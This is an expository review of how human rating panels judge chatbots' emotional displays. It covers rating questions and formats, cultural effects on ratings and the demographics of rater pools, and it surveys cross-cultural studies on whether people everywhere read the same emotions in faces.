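# Cultural differences in reading emotion and the choice of human raters for chatbots' emotional displays

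## What do raters judge when a chatbot displays emotion?

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in text or speech. Many chatbots now also produce signals that people read as emotion, such as a warm phrase, a pause before bad news, or a smile on an animated face. The term "emotional display" covers any such signal, whether or not the system feels anything.

Developers usually find out whether a display works by asking people to rate it. They recruit these raters from a population called the pool, and the people who do the rating are the panel. A panel is often small and often comes from one or two countries, while the chatbot may have users in many more. Psychologists have studied how humans read each other's emotions for decades. They call the person who shows an emotion the expresser and the person who reads it the perceiver, and they still disagree about how far people everywhere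 read the same emotions in a face. A chatbot complicates the question because it is an expresser that didn't grow up in any culture.

### Channels of display

Text is the simplest channel through which a chatbot displays emotion. ChatGPT users can turn the chatbot's warmth, enthusiasm and use of emoji up or down, and OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates these settings with replies to a request for job interview tips. The warmer reply begins "You've got this", while the less warm one begins "Preparation should include company research". The emoji example adds a magnifying glass after the advice to research the company and a star after the advice to prepare good stories. The advice hardly changes, so a rater who prefers one version is responding mostly to how the advice is expressed.

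When a chatbot speaks, raters can also judge its pitch, pace, loudness and listening sounds. GPT-Live, the family of voice models that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time, so it can say "mhmm" while the user is still talking (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026). One user may hear that sound as interest and another as impatience.

Some chatbots have a face. In November 2026, Meta gave its assistant Muse a voice mode with an animated avatar, at first only for users in the United States. The avatar's expressions follow its speech, and it reacts while the user talks (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode*).

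Gesture and posture can support or contradict a speaker's words. In *When Words and Bodies Disagree*, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2026) show a virtual speaker who says "I am happy for you" while her body communicates something else. Raters who saw only a transcript would take the congratulation at face value. The paper sorts such mismatches by function. A bored posture can turn praise into sarcasm, a friendly one can soften a criticism, and body language can reveal distress despite calm words. Observers in the experiments perceived the intended shifts in attitude and emotion.

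### Four questions for a rater

The question "How good is this display?" is too vague to produce a useful rating, because a rater could be judging which emotion the display shows, how strong it is, how natural it looks or sounds, or whether it suits the situation.

The VoiceMOS Challenge, a yearly competition in which teams write software to predict listeners' ratings of speech, separates several of these judgements. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of samples from 13 speech synthesisers in five categories: neutral, happy, sad, angry and surprised. Four to nine listeners heard each sample. Each listener marked which emotions they could hear, rated how well the speech matched the intended emotion, and separately rated the quality of the synthesis. Separate ratings matter because a voice can be clear and fluent even when nobody hears the anger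 it should convey.

Raters need a separate question about strength, because a display can show the right emotion too strongly or too weakly. Speech engineers build controls for strength, such as the numerical factor in *Speaker-agnostic Emotion Vector for Cross-speaker Emotion Intensity Control* (2025). The listeners who judged speech quality in that study heard samples at a factor of 0.9, but they rated naturalness, and those ratings don't show whether 0.9 sounds like mild irritation or fury. The raters in *EmoSteer-TTS* (2025) came closer to judging strength. They heard a series of utterances whose emotion grew step by step, for instance from neutral to angry, and judged how smooth the change sounded, though even a smooth increase may end up too strong for some listeners.

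Evaluators work hardest to isolate naturalness from other qualities. *EmoSteer-TTS* has a separate scale for it, with an instruction to ignore how expressive the speech is. For gestures, researchers turn off the sound. In *Vision-Language System using Open-Source LLMs for Gestures in Medical Interpreter Robots* (2026), 26 participants watched silent clips to answer "How human-like is the robot's gesture in this video?" and clips with speech to answer "How well do the robot's movements in this video reflect the speech?" Raters in *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* (2026) also judged motion quality from muted clips. They used other clips, with sound, to judge whether the gestures came at the right moment and matched the content.

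Whether an emotional display fits the words is a separate question from whether the listener welcomes it. An outsider can judge the fit. In *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks* (2026), raters could see a dialogue's subtitles and scored the voice on "Is the emotional delivery appropriate for the content?" Only the person in the conversation can report whether the display is welcome. A cheerful tone may suit a sentence and still irritate a customer who has called to close a dead parent's account.

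Whether chatbots or humans score higher can depend on whether raters are asked about empathy or about the conversation as a whole. In *The Illusion of Empathy*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024) analysed 155 text conversations about news articles, 96 of them with a chatbot instructed to act like a highly empathetic person. Afterwards the users themselves rated on a seven-point scale whether their partner "had genuine empathy", and some also rated the conversation as a whole on a five-point scale. The chatbots scored lower than human partners on empathy but higher on the conversation. The word "genuine" may have lowered the chatbots' empathy scores, since a "Bot:" label marked their lines and some users may doubt that any program can have genuine empathy. But the chatbots also scored lower on more specific items, such as whether the partner could see the user's point of view.

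### Rating formats

The answer format also affects the result. In a forced choice, the rater must pick one emotion from a fixed list. The answers are easy to score, but a rater who hears embarrassment in a voice and is offered only "happy, sad, angry, surprised, neutral" must pick one of those, so the evaluator never learns about the embarrassment. The VoiceMOS listeners could tick more than one emotion, and the organisers kept the share of listeners who chose each one, which preserves disagreement that a single winning label would hide.

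In free labelling, raters write down whatever word comes to mind instead of choosing from a list, so they can give answers that a list would have left out. Someone then has to decide whether "irritated" and "fed up" count as the same answer. Comparing answers across languages also raises translation problems, because languages divide up emotions differently, and some have one word for both anger and sadness.

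Most speech evaluations use a five-point scale. The average of the listeners' ratings is called the mean opinion score, or MOS. Some evaluators describe what each point means. On the naturalness scale in *EmoSteer-TTS*, a 5 means speech that nobody could distinguish from a human's, and a 2 means intelligible but clearly robotic speech. When the panel is small, the average depends heavily on each listener. With four listeners, one person who gives a 1 instead of a 5 lowers the score by a full point. The average can also hide disagreement. If half the panel gives a voice a 5 and half gives it a 1, it gets the same 3.0 as a voice that everyone rates 3. When the two halves come from different countries, the MOS alone won't show that the two groups disagreed.

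In an A/B preference test, raters choose the better of two displays. OpenAI tested GPT-Live this way against its older voice mode, in conversations of five to ten minutes. Some studies allow a tie. In *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) add a reference recording. Listeners decide which of two utterances is emotionally closer to it, and how strongly they prefer that one. People often find comparing easier than grading, but a preference alone does not show whether the preferred display was good or what the rater liked about it.

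Researchers also need a way to describe displays without relying on emotion words. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated it is. Anger and sadness both have negative valence, but anger is high in arousal and sadness is usually low. Contentment is pleasant and low in arousal. Each emotion can be plotted as a point on these two axes, and an engineer can adjust the emotion in a voice by changing two numbers. The Facial Action Coding System breaks a facial expression down into action units, each the movement of one muscle or muscle group. One unit pulls up the corners of the lips, another raises the cheeks, and together they make a broad smile. Action units describe a face's movements without specifying what emotion people see in them. The two systems can be used together. For the virtual human in *The Effect of Empathic Expression Levels in Virtual Human Interaction*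 (2025), the developers combined action units within a valence–arousal space to determine its facial expression.

### How culture enters a rating

Suppose a panel in Ohio gives a cheerful synthetic voice an average of 4.2 for how well it fits a call to a bank, and a panel in Osaka gives the same recording 3.4. The gap could have at least three causes, and the developer would need to respond differently to each.

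The listeners in Osaka may hear surprise or nervousness in the rising pitch that the Ohio panel hears as cheerful. If so, the developer has to change the sound itself.

Raters may instead hear the same cheerfulness but think it out of place from a bank's chatbot. Every society has display rules, which are learned norms about when, to whom and how strongly a person should show an emotion. These rules can differ sharply between societies. The Kaluli of Papua New Guinea encourage displays of anger, while the Utku Inuit of northern Canada condemn them. A Kaluli and an Utku listener might agree that a voice sounds angry but disagree about whether it should. A developer who faces this kind of difference can keep the cue and make it less intense, or save it for other occasions.

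Alternatively, the two panels may hear the same thing and like it equally well, but people in Osaka may give fewer fives. Survey researchers call this habit a response style. It would lower the ratings of every voice in the test, including the flat ones, and the developer would have no reason to change anything.

Panels' average ratings can differ because the panels hear different emotions, have different norms about which emotions fit, or use the rating scale differently, and the gap looks the same in all three cases. Asking the panels which emotion they hear before asking whether it fits helps to separate the first two causes. An A/B comparison removes most of the effect of scale habits because listeners don't give a number, but a preference for the calmer of two voices could still come from either of the other two causes.

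### What a matched pool matches

Researchers can guard against cultural misreadings of a human speaker by recruiting raters from the speaker's culture, such as Japanese listeners for recordings of a Japanese speaker. A chatbot was not brought up in any culture, so it is unclear which raters would match it.

A chatbot's emotional expressions come from people. OpenAI worked with professional voice actors, talent agencies and casting directors to find ChatGPT's first five voices, according to its article *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen*. Emma and Nora, two video chatbots that the Seattle company Nuance Labs released in November 2026, draw on the faces, voices and performances of professional actresses. The mannerisms that the company built in include a long blink and a slight squint (Fox, 2026, *AI video chatbots are remarkably lifelike*). A text chatbot gets its phrasing from the writing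 in its training data and from the people who graded its drafts.

Users in other countries can hear those origins in a chatbot's voice. eWeek's *GPT-Live Explained* reports that in a demonstration of Hindi translation, GPT-Live spoke with a heavy American accent and in stilted, bookish phrases. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may have a non-native accent in some languages. A way of sounding sorry or pleased could also pass from the source speakers to users.

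A matched pool of raters can mean people like the system's intended users or people like those whose expressions the system imitates. If a company trains a voice on recordings of American actors and sells it in Japan, for example, matched raters could be Japanese or American. Which group an evaluator needs depends on the purpose of the test.

| What the company wants to know | What it could ask | Whom it should ask |
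|---|---|---|
| Do customers hear the intended emotion? | Which emotion do you hear? | Japanese listeners who resemble the customers |
| Do customers want that much of it? | Is this too strong for a call to your bank? | Japanese listeners who resemble the customers |
| Does the voice express sadness the way the actors' compatriots do? | Does this sound like a sad American? | American listeners |

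The two panels can disagree without either being wrong. If the American listeners find the sadness true to life and the Japanese listeners find it overdone, the company has copied the emotion accurately, but the product is unsuitable for Japanese users. The company would miss this problem if it used only an American panel.

An experiment by Zhou, Atmaja and Sakti (2026), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, comes close to having people judge a chatbot's emotional displays. They trained a synthetic voice on nine hours of emotional speech in American English and gave it two controls, valence and arousal. Ten Japanese, ten Chinese and ten Indonesian participants then tuned it. For each target emotion, such as sadness, the program spoke a sentence at several combinations of valence and arousal, and the participant picked the versions that sounded most like the target. The program kept those settings,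 blended them into new ones with a small random shift, and played the next batch. Most participants were satisfied within three rounds.

Most of the points they chose differed from the American averages for the same emotions. The Japanese participants tended to place negative emotions at lower arousal and wanted stronger expression for positive ones. Zhou and colleagues then played new listeners two unlabelled versions of the speech, one set to the American average and one to the average for the listener's own group. The Japanese listeners preferred the version tuned by Japanese participants 65.6% of the time. The voice had scored 3.75 out of 5 for naturalness, against 4.04 for the original human recordings, but that score did not show that the emotions were in the wrong place for these listeners.

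The study had only 15 new listeners across all three groups, and the training speech was English, whereas a product for Japan would normally speak Japanese. The tuning task also does not show why the Japanese participants chose a quieter sadness. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a tendency toward restraint, which would be a norm, but the participants may equally have heard the louder versions as a different emotion. The experiment also covered only the users' side, with no American panel. The American averages came from emotion-recognition software, so the experiment cannot show whether the voice sounded sad in a way that Americans would recognise as their own.

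Some products would need both panels. A Japanese student who practises English with such a voice may want to learn how Americans sound when they are annoyed. American listeners would have to confirm that the annoyance sounds realistic, and only Japanese students could show whether they recognized it.

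## Who rates these displays today?

Readers of a published evaluation often cannot tell whether the raters resembled the system's users or the people whose expressions the system imitates. Many papers on synthetic voices and gestures do not report where the raters live or what their first language is, and some do not report how many raters there were.

### Reporting up to 2022

In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS* (2023), Chiang, Huang and Lee examined 80 papers on synthetic speech from the 2022 Interspeech conference, all of which used mean opinion scores. Of these papers, 61.3% did not report whether the raters were native speakers of the language they heard. Only nine gave the raters' location, and about a third did not give the number of raters.

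Most of the papers, 62 of the 80, also did not name a recruitment platform. Eleven of the other 18 used Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and two used Prolific, a similar site popular with researchers. Chiang and colleagues add that graduate students often recruit raters through their personal networks.

A study may have used suitable raters even if its paper omits their background. For example, a laboratory in Beijing that tests a Mandarin voice on its own students has matched its raters by language. But a laboratory's location doesn't reliably indicate who took part. One South Korean gesture study recruited its 46 raters on MTurk, and 45 of them were from the United States.

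That study is among the 22 in *A Review of Evaluation Practices of Gesture Generation in Embodied Conversational Agents* (2021), by Wolfert, Robinson and Belpaeme. Embodied conversational agents are robots and animated characters that talk and gesture. More than half of the studies gave no rater details such as average age, gender or cultural background. The median panel had 35 people. Sixteen studies took place outside English-speaking countries, most often in Germany, Japan and France, so the field was fairly international, though each panel was usually local.

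Six of the 22 reviewed studies used raters who were readily available, such as students on campus. Wolfert and colleagues warn that such raters give a narrow cultural and social viewpoint and may mark down gestures that people elsewhere find natural. They recommend diverse raters who reflect the system's training data, but that would not match the raters to the system's users.

The organisers of the GENEA Challenge 2020, in which research teams built gesture systems from recordings of a single English-speaking actor, described their raters in more detail. *A Large, Crowdsourced Evaluation of Gesture Generation Systems on Common Data* (Kucherenko, Jonell and colleagues, 2021) reports two panels of 125 people each. One panel judged how human-like the movements were, and the other how well they suited the speech. The organisers recruited both panels through Prolific and limited them to the United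 Kingdom, Ireland, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

| Continent of residence | Human-likeness panel | Appropriateness panel |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 69 | 78 |
| North America | 48 | 39 |
| Asia | 5 | 3 |
| Oceania | 0 | 4 |
| South America | 2 | 0 |
| Africa | 1 | 1 |

In both panels, 117 of the 125 raters lived in Europe or North America, and 116 were native English speakers. Given the country filter, "Europe" probably means mainly Britain and Ireland. The raters matched the actor's language reasonably well, but their ratings could not show how his gestures would look to viewers in Germany or Japan.

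Robotics research has a similar bias. In *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023) reviewed 827 studies from a leading conference on human–robot interaction, covering 2006 to 2022. Participants tended to come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Speech researchers have since tried to improve reporting. In March 2025, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues published *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, a guide with a checklist for peer reviewers. They recommend that every description of a listening test give at least the number of listeners, the number of samples per system, the number of ratings per sample, the statistical test, the question and the rating scale.

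The listeners' country and native language are not on that minimum list. Under a separate item, authors should describe the listener population "sufficiently" and choose listeners qualified to judge the paper's claim. If a voice is for language learners, for instance, learners should take part. Each reviewer must decide how much description is enough, and a paper can include all the minimum information without stating whether its listeners speak the language.

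*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) reports that tests of a particular product normally use native speakers as listeners, because they stand in for the product's users. It also concludes that listening tests have developed more slowly than the technology they assess. In gesture research, *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (2024) examined 24 papers published from 2022 onward and found that their results were not directly comparable.

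Seven evaluations from 2025 and 2026 show the range of current practice, but they are too few to establish how common each approach is. Four concern emotional speech. *Sympatheia* (2026) presents a voice assistant that adapts its replies to the user's emotion, and *LuxEmo* (2026) presents a collection of expressive speech in Luxembourgish. *AffectCodec* (2026) describes a way to encode speech without losing its emotion, and *EmoTra-TTS* (2026) describes a voice whose emotion changes partway through an utterance. The other three concern gestures. *RoboGesture* (2026) tests a system for humanoid robots, and *VarGes* (2025) tests one for animated figures. *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation for Holistic Co-Speech Gesture Generation* is the study that used separate muted and audible clips.

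| Evaluation | Number of raters | Background in the description of raters | Missing from that description |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sympatheia* | 20 | Native English speakers in the United States | Cultural background beyond country and language |
| *LuxEmo* | 20 | Native Luxembourgish speakers | Country of residence |
| *AffectCodec* | 24 | None | Country and language |
| *EmoTra-TTS* | 21, of whom 10 gave the opinion scores | Paid team of researchers and non-technical listeners | Country and language |
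| *RoboGesture* | 100 | None | Country and language |
| *VarGes* | 31 | Undergraduates aged 18 to 29 | Country and language |
| *Perceptually Grounded and Semantics-Aware Evaluation* | 49 for muted clips, 52 for clips with sound | Fluent in English; age and gender given | Country and native language |

Only *Sympatheia* reports both the country and the native language of its raters. The *LuxEmo* raters speak the language being tested, as they must in almost any test of Luxembourgish, but the paper cautions that the small sample limits its conclusions. In *VarGes*, 18 of the 31 student raters had done research in deep learning, the technique behind such systems, so they may have noticed different flaws than ordinary users would.

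The raters' background matters particularly for *Sympatheia* because they scored whether each reply suited the user's emotion, and the instructions reserved high scores for replies that specifically acknowledged how the user felt. That instruction contains a norm about how to comfort someone. Some users may prefer an assistant that solves the problem without commenting on their mood, and ratings from 20 Americans who followed this instruction cannot show how common that preference is in other countries.

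In Liu and colleagues' study, chatbot users rated their partners' empathy. The description of the raters covers age, sex, education, income and race, but not where they lived. One dataset had 77 raters and the other had 55, and nearly 80% of each group were White.

A large panel is not necessarily varied. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), 654 people aged 18 to 82, half of them women, listened to customer-service voices. All were native English speakers living in the United States. This panel suits a company that answers American customers' calls, but adding another thousand Americans would not show the company how the voices sound to listeners in India.

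The mismatch is clearest when a test includes speech from several cultures but listeners from only a few of them. The recordings in *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026) cover ten English accents. Of the 25 listeners, 19 reported a US accent, three an English one, two a Canadian one and one a Scottish one. They judged naturalness and whether two samples had the same speaker or accent, but not emotion. Huang and colleagues later used the ratings in the VoiceMOS Challenge. Any rating software trained on them learns mostly from the judgments of listeners with US accents.

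Ratings can also shape a display directly. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Prolific participants scored the gestures of Pepper, a humanoid robot, for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity. The researchers used 1,000 pieces of feedback from each round to retrain the language model that produced the gestures, then showed the new gestures to new raters. Any preference the raters shared, such as one for large gestures, would have carried over to the robot. The researchers acknowledge that cultural and language biases remain because the robot's phrases were in English.

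### Projects that match their raters

Some projects do recruit raters by culture. In *CultureConverse*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well chatbots give practical help in ten East and Southeast Asian regions. In one dialogue, a Malaysian Chinese father is arranging a wedding tea ceremony at a hotel and wants to burn incense despite the fire rules. A rater has to know what the family would expect and what the hotel would plausibly allow.

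The researchers recruited 42 annotators. Some were project contributors with regional expertise. Others were student assistants at the researchers' universities, whom the team assigned to their home regions. The team found specialists through professional networks for languages and communities that these two groups did not cover well. For dialogues in languages other than English, the team required native or professional fluency.

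Tan and colleagues matched every annotator to a region and, where feasible, to a particular community. The full dataset distinguishes 58 communities, so the 42 annotators could hardly have included a match for each. The annotators rated 1,250 dialogues on six scales, with three independent ratings per dialogue on each scale, partly to check whether a language model could score the rest. The scales included helpfulness and cultural typicality but not emotional display. The same recruitment method would work for rating a warm reply or a sad voice, and it shows that student raters can be both convenient and culturally matched when a project has partners in enough countries.

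Commercial platforms can also supply matched raters. *CuBEs* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour in different cultural settings, used a crowdwork platform to find at least five annotators with a national or ethnic affiliation to each of 12 cultures. *NormViz* (2026), which concerns cultural norms in images, used Prolific to filter candidates by self-reported country and, where relevant, ethnicity. To show they could do the work, candidates then had to label at least four of five unambiguous image pairs correctly before joining the study.

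### Why panels stay small and uniform

A single online panel is cheap. Chiang and colleagues paid nine Prolific raters $10 each to score 200 recordings, for a total of $90 in pay. Raters in other countries don't necessarily charge more. Hourly rates in *CuBEs* ranged from $5 in India to $13 in the United States and $15 in Germany and Canada. Running several panels is likely to be the greater expense, since each needs its own recruitment, quality checks and perhaps translation.

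A single panel is also quicker to organise, and crowdwork sites can return many ratings in a short time, but their coverage is uneven. Wolfert and colleagues note that most MTurk users are in the United States, and the *CultureConverse* team had to recruit some of its annotators from outside its universities.

The language of the material also limits who can rate it. *DuoGesture* (2026) recruited Prolific participants from English-speaking countries to judge whether gestures suited recorded speech. As an attention check, they had to identify what the speaker was talking about. Someone who could not follow English would have failed the check and could not have judged whether the gestures matched the meaning.

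The raters' background matters little for some questions. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025) cites a study in which people rated audio-compression defects in their own and in foreign languages. Their ratings did not differ significantly, although they listened longer to high-quality audio in a foreign language. Listeners can notice a crackle without knowing the language, but this result does not show that they can also recognize irritation in a speaker's voice.

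Researchers who only want to know which of two systems is better have another defence: a uniform panel reduces noise. Raters differ in strictness, and people from similar backgrounds may differ less. Suppose that a rater's score for a system is the sum of three parts:

score = quality of the system + leniency of the rater + random error

If the same person rates systems A and B, her leniency or strictness shifts both scores equally. Subtracting one score from the other removes that shift and leaves the difference in quality plus some random error.

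The GENEA organisers relied on this kind of pairing. Their raters saw several systems side by side, and scores varied widely, partly because some raters were harsher than others. Kucherenko and colleagues compared scores that the same person gave on the same page, and found significant differences between 24 of 28 pairs of conditions for human-likeness and 29 of 36 for appropriateness.

But pairing removes leniency from a mixed panel just as well as from a uniform one. A strict rater in Osaka and a lenient one in Ohio can both show that they prefer A to B. A mixed panel can add disagreement about which system is better, but the equation has no term for that because it assumes that a system's quality is the same for everyone. If Americans prefer A and Japanese listeners prefer B, an all-American panel produces a more consistent result by leaving the Japanese listeners out. This doesn't matter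 to a company that sells only in the United States, but one that sells in both countries needs to know that Japanese listeners prefer B.

Different panels sometimes agree. Chiang and colleagues played the same English recordings to American raters on Prolific and to students at their university in Taiwan, whose first language was Chinese. Both groups ranked three synthetic voices in the same order for naturalness. Ratings from Americans on MTurk, however, did not differ significantly between the voices, so the two American panels disagreed with each other more than the Prolific and Taiwanese panels did. The MTurk and student panels had 90 people each, the Prolific panel had only nine, and none of them judged emotion. Even so, a paper that describes its raters only as "American" omits the recruitment platform, which can change the result.

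## Do people everywhere read the same emotions in a face?

If people everywhere read the same emotions in a face, a developer could ask a panel in any country whether an avatar looks angry or afraid. The developer would need local raters only to judge whether users welcome the anger. *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies* (Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues, 2016) reports that a large majority of emotion researchers endorsed universal recognition in a 2014 survey. But the paper's own experiments are among several that found much less agreement than the classic studies from New Guinea did.

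### Basic emotion theory

According to basic emotion theory, humans inherit a small set of distinct emotions, each with its own facial expression. The usual list is happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. The standard photographs show happiness as a smile, sadness as a pout, anger as a scowl, disgust as a wrinkled nose and fear as a wide-eyed gasp. The theory allows for display rules, which are social norms about when to show an emotion, so it doesn't predict that everyone will show the same expression at a funeral.

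The theory predicts that someone who has had almost no contact with the expresser's culture will still see anger in the scowl and fear in the gasp. Its main opponents, the constructionists, think that people learn concepts such as anger and fear from their culture and use them to interpret faces. They expect outsiders like this to agree on whether a face looks pleasant, and perhaps on how activated it looks, but not on which unpleasant emotion it shows.

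The American psychologists Paul Ekman and Carroll Izard both began testing the prediction in the 1960s. Ekman (1993) recalls that neither knew about the other because their shared adviser hadn't told them. Each found high agreement across Western and Eastern literate cultures about which emotion word fitted a face. Izard found that the agreement held for most emotions even when people chose their own words. But people in these cultures may have learned each other's expressions by watching the same films, so a stricter test needed people who had not seen those films.

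### The New Guinea studies

Ekman looked for such people among the Fore, who live in the highlands of New Guinea and then had no writing. In *Constants across Cultures in the Face and Emotion* (1971), Ekman and Wallace Friesen told each participant a short story, laid out three photographs of faces and asked which one fitted the story.

The textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces the stories. In the one for sadness, a person's child or mother has died and the person "feels very sad". In one for disgust, the person is looking at something that smells bad. In the much longer story for fear, a person sits alone in a house in an empty village, without a knife, axe or bow, while a wild pig stands in the doorway and won't leave. Several stories name the emotion outright, so participants had to match a face to an emotion the researchers had supplied, which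 is easier than saying what emotion a face shows.

Ekman and Friesen concluded that particular facial movements are universally linked to particular emotions, but the strength of the evidence varies by emotion. Crivelli and colleagues report that in earlier choice tasks in small-scale societies, a median of 88% of participants matched the smile to happiness. In the studies of the 1960s and 1970s, no other emotion consistently reached 70%, the lower end of the range that two reviewers had proposed as the mark of universal recognition.

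The researchers also ran the test in reverse, asking people in New Guinea to show how they would look in various situations. According to Paul Ekman Group's *Universal Facial Expressions*, one man posed as if his child had just died, as if he was about to fight and as if he had stepped on a smelly dead pig. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) recount in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* that American participants identified the posed emotions with high accuracy. This result is harder to dismiss as a product of American photographs, because the people posing were from New Guinea. But posed faces may differ from the faces people make when they actually feel something. This matters less for a chatbot, since an avatar's designers also choose its expressions deliberately.

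Critics have questioned how isolated the Fore were and how neutral the testing was. The Fore had dealt with settlers and missionaries for years. Richard Sorenson, a member of Ekman's expedition, later described the trouble with using translators, who may have steered participants towards the expected answer when talking with them.

### Sorting and pointing

For decades, few researchers repeated the test. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues, 2020) lists only three papers before 2008 that reported formal experiments on the basic emotions in small-scale societies. It lists eleven more between 2008 and 2020, of which four supported universality and seven found substantial variation.

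One of the seven took place among the Himba, semi-nomadic herders in north-western Namibia. In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) asked 54 Himba and 68 American participants to sort 36 photographs into piles so that everyone in a pile was feeling the same thing. The photographs showed six African Americans, each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Half the participants sorted freely. The other half first heard the six category words in their own language and were regularly reminded of them.

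In the free sort, the Americans sorted smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces into separate groups but mixed the sad faces with the disgusted ones. The Himba also grouped the smiling faces together and the wide-eyed faces together, but mixed scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. When the researchers asked what was in each pile, the Himba mostly described actions, such as laughing or looking at something. They used an average of 0.8 emotion words each, compared with 4.5 for the Americans.

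After the Americans heard the six words, their sorts formed six clear groups, one for each posed expression. The words changed the Himba sorts less, and only the smiling and wide-eyed faces formed clean groups. Gendron and colleagues also calculated how consistently each person kept faces of one type together. The Himba averaged 49.6% and the Americans 67.1%. Across the two cultures combined, the average was about 59% with the words and 54% without them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence that the two groups sorted differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that emotion words caused the Americans' pattern.

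Crivelli and colleagues used a simpler task in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea. They learned the local language and lived on the islands for months before testing. Each child saw six photographs, heard one emotion word and pointed to the person who felt that way. They did this once with male faces and once with female faces, in random order. The researchers tested 68 Trobriand children and adolescents and 113 schoolchildren in Madrid.

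| Emotion word | Trobriand participants who chose the predicted face | Spanish participants who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 58% | 100% |
| Sadness | 46% | 98% |
| Fear | 31% | 93% |
| Disgust | 25% | 83% |
| Anger | 7% | 91% |

With six faces, random pointing would be right about 17% of the time. The Trobriand participants did better than that for most emotions, but they matched the scowl to anger less often than random pointing would. Crivelli and colleagues repeated the test with 36 children and adolescents on Matemo Island in Mozambique, where 56% matched the smile to happiness and the figures for the other emotions ranged from 22% to 53%.

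### How the task changes the answer

A result of 60% can be good or poor depending on how many faces the participant could choose from. Psychologists often correct for guessing with this formula, where *p* is the share of correct answers and *k* is the number of choices:

corrected score = (*p* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

Correcting for guessing lowers a score of 60% correct to 20% when there are two faces to choose from, and to 52% when there are six. The formula removes the effect of blind guessing, but not of informed guesses that don't depend on recognising a particular emotion.

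Suppose a woman must label a face as happy, surprised, afraid, angry, disgusted or sad, and can tell only that it looks unpleasant and highly activated. She can rule out three of the words and guess among afraid, angry and disgusted. She will be right a third of the time, twice the rate of a blind guess, without being able to tell fear from anger. To identify happiness, she needs to notice only that a face looks pleasant, because the smile is usually the only pleasant expression in the set. In the Trobriand study, which also offered a neutral face, 23% of answers for happiness went to that face. Including it may partly explain why agreement was 30 points below the earlier median.

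Participants can also work by elimination. A man who has already matched the pout to sadness and the scowl to anger may pick the wrinkled nose for disgust because he hasn't matched it to anything yet. The Trobriand study prevented this by giving each child only one emotion word. Even without elimination, people may converge on an answer only because it is the least bad one available. Hoemann, Crittenden and colleagues (2019) argue that the context a task supplies can make emotions appear universal, and choice tasks have made even invented emotion categories look universal.

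Gendron and colleagues ran an experiment that separates some of these effects with the Hadza, who hunt and gather in northern Tanzania. They told 54 Hadza adults a short story containing an emotion word, then showed them two faces to choose between. In some trials the faces differed in valence, arousal or both. In others they matched on both, such as a scowl beside a gasp, so only recognising the specific emotion would help. A comparison group of 48 Americans did the same task. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

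| Difference between the two faces | Hadza choosing the predicted face | Americans choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Valence and arousal | 80% | 90% |
| Valence only | 77% | 87% |
| Arousal only | 62% | 83% |
| Neither | 64% | 87% |

The Hadza did well whenever one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant. Without that difference, their accuracy dropped much more than the Americans' did, though it stayed above chance. In the hardest trials, Hadza with no schooling and little Swahili scored clearly above chance only for fear. Participants with more years of school were also more likely to choose the gasping face for fear, which suggests that people can learn the link.

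In a separate free-labelling task, 43 Hadza and 45 Americans said what the person in each photograph was feeling. Agreement usually drops in such tasks because participants don't get a list, a story or a second face to compare. The Americans gave the expected emotion or a synonym 73% of the time, compared with 24% for the Hadza.

The emotion the Hadza seemed to recognise better depended on the task. For fear, they chose the gasp in 72% of the hardest trials, or 44% after correction for guessing, but only 7% called it fear when they had to supply the word. Two thirds called the scowl angry, but in the choice task they picked it for anger only 61% of the time, or 22% after correction.

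The fear story may have helped people pick the wide-eyed face because someone in danger needs to watch the threat, whatever they feel. The naming task may have made anger seem better recognized than it was, because the Hadza used their word for anger widely. A quarter of them applied it to the pout and a fifth to the gasp. A study that used only one of these tasks would have reported fear or anger, depending on the task, as the best candidate for a universal expression.

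### Vocabulary and unfamiliar tests

Universalists can reply that naming and sorting tasks measure more than perception. A dictionary of the Hadza language contains about 21 clear terms for mental states, while English has hundreds for emotions alone. When a Hadza participant says "smiling" or "crying", the researchers don't count it as "happy" or "sad", but the speaker may still understand how the person feels. In the naming task, 58% described the smile as smiling or laughing, and 42% described the pout as crying.

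Unfamiliar tasks may also lower scores. Some Himba participants first sorted the photographs by who was in them, so the researchers had to explain the task again. They excluded two participants who never sorted by emotion. The Himba emotion words were translations of American categories, and Gendron and colleagues acknowledge that some may be recent borrowings that people seldom use.

These objections weaken any claim that the Himba or Hadza see no emotion in a face. They explain the Trobriand results less well, because participants there only had to understand one word and point at a photograph, which all of them did readily. The Hadza participants didn't have to produce words in their choice task either, and they did well when the faces differed in valence. If they hadn't understood the procedure, they should have struggled there too.

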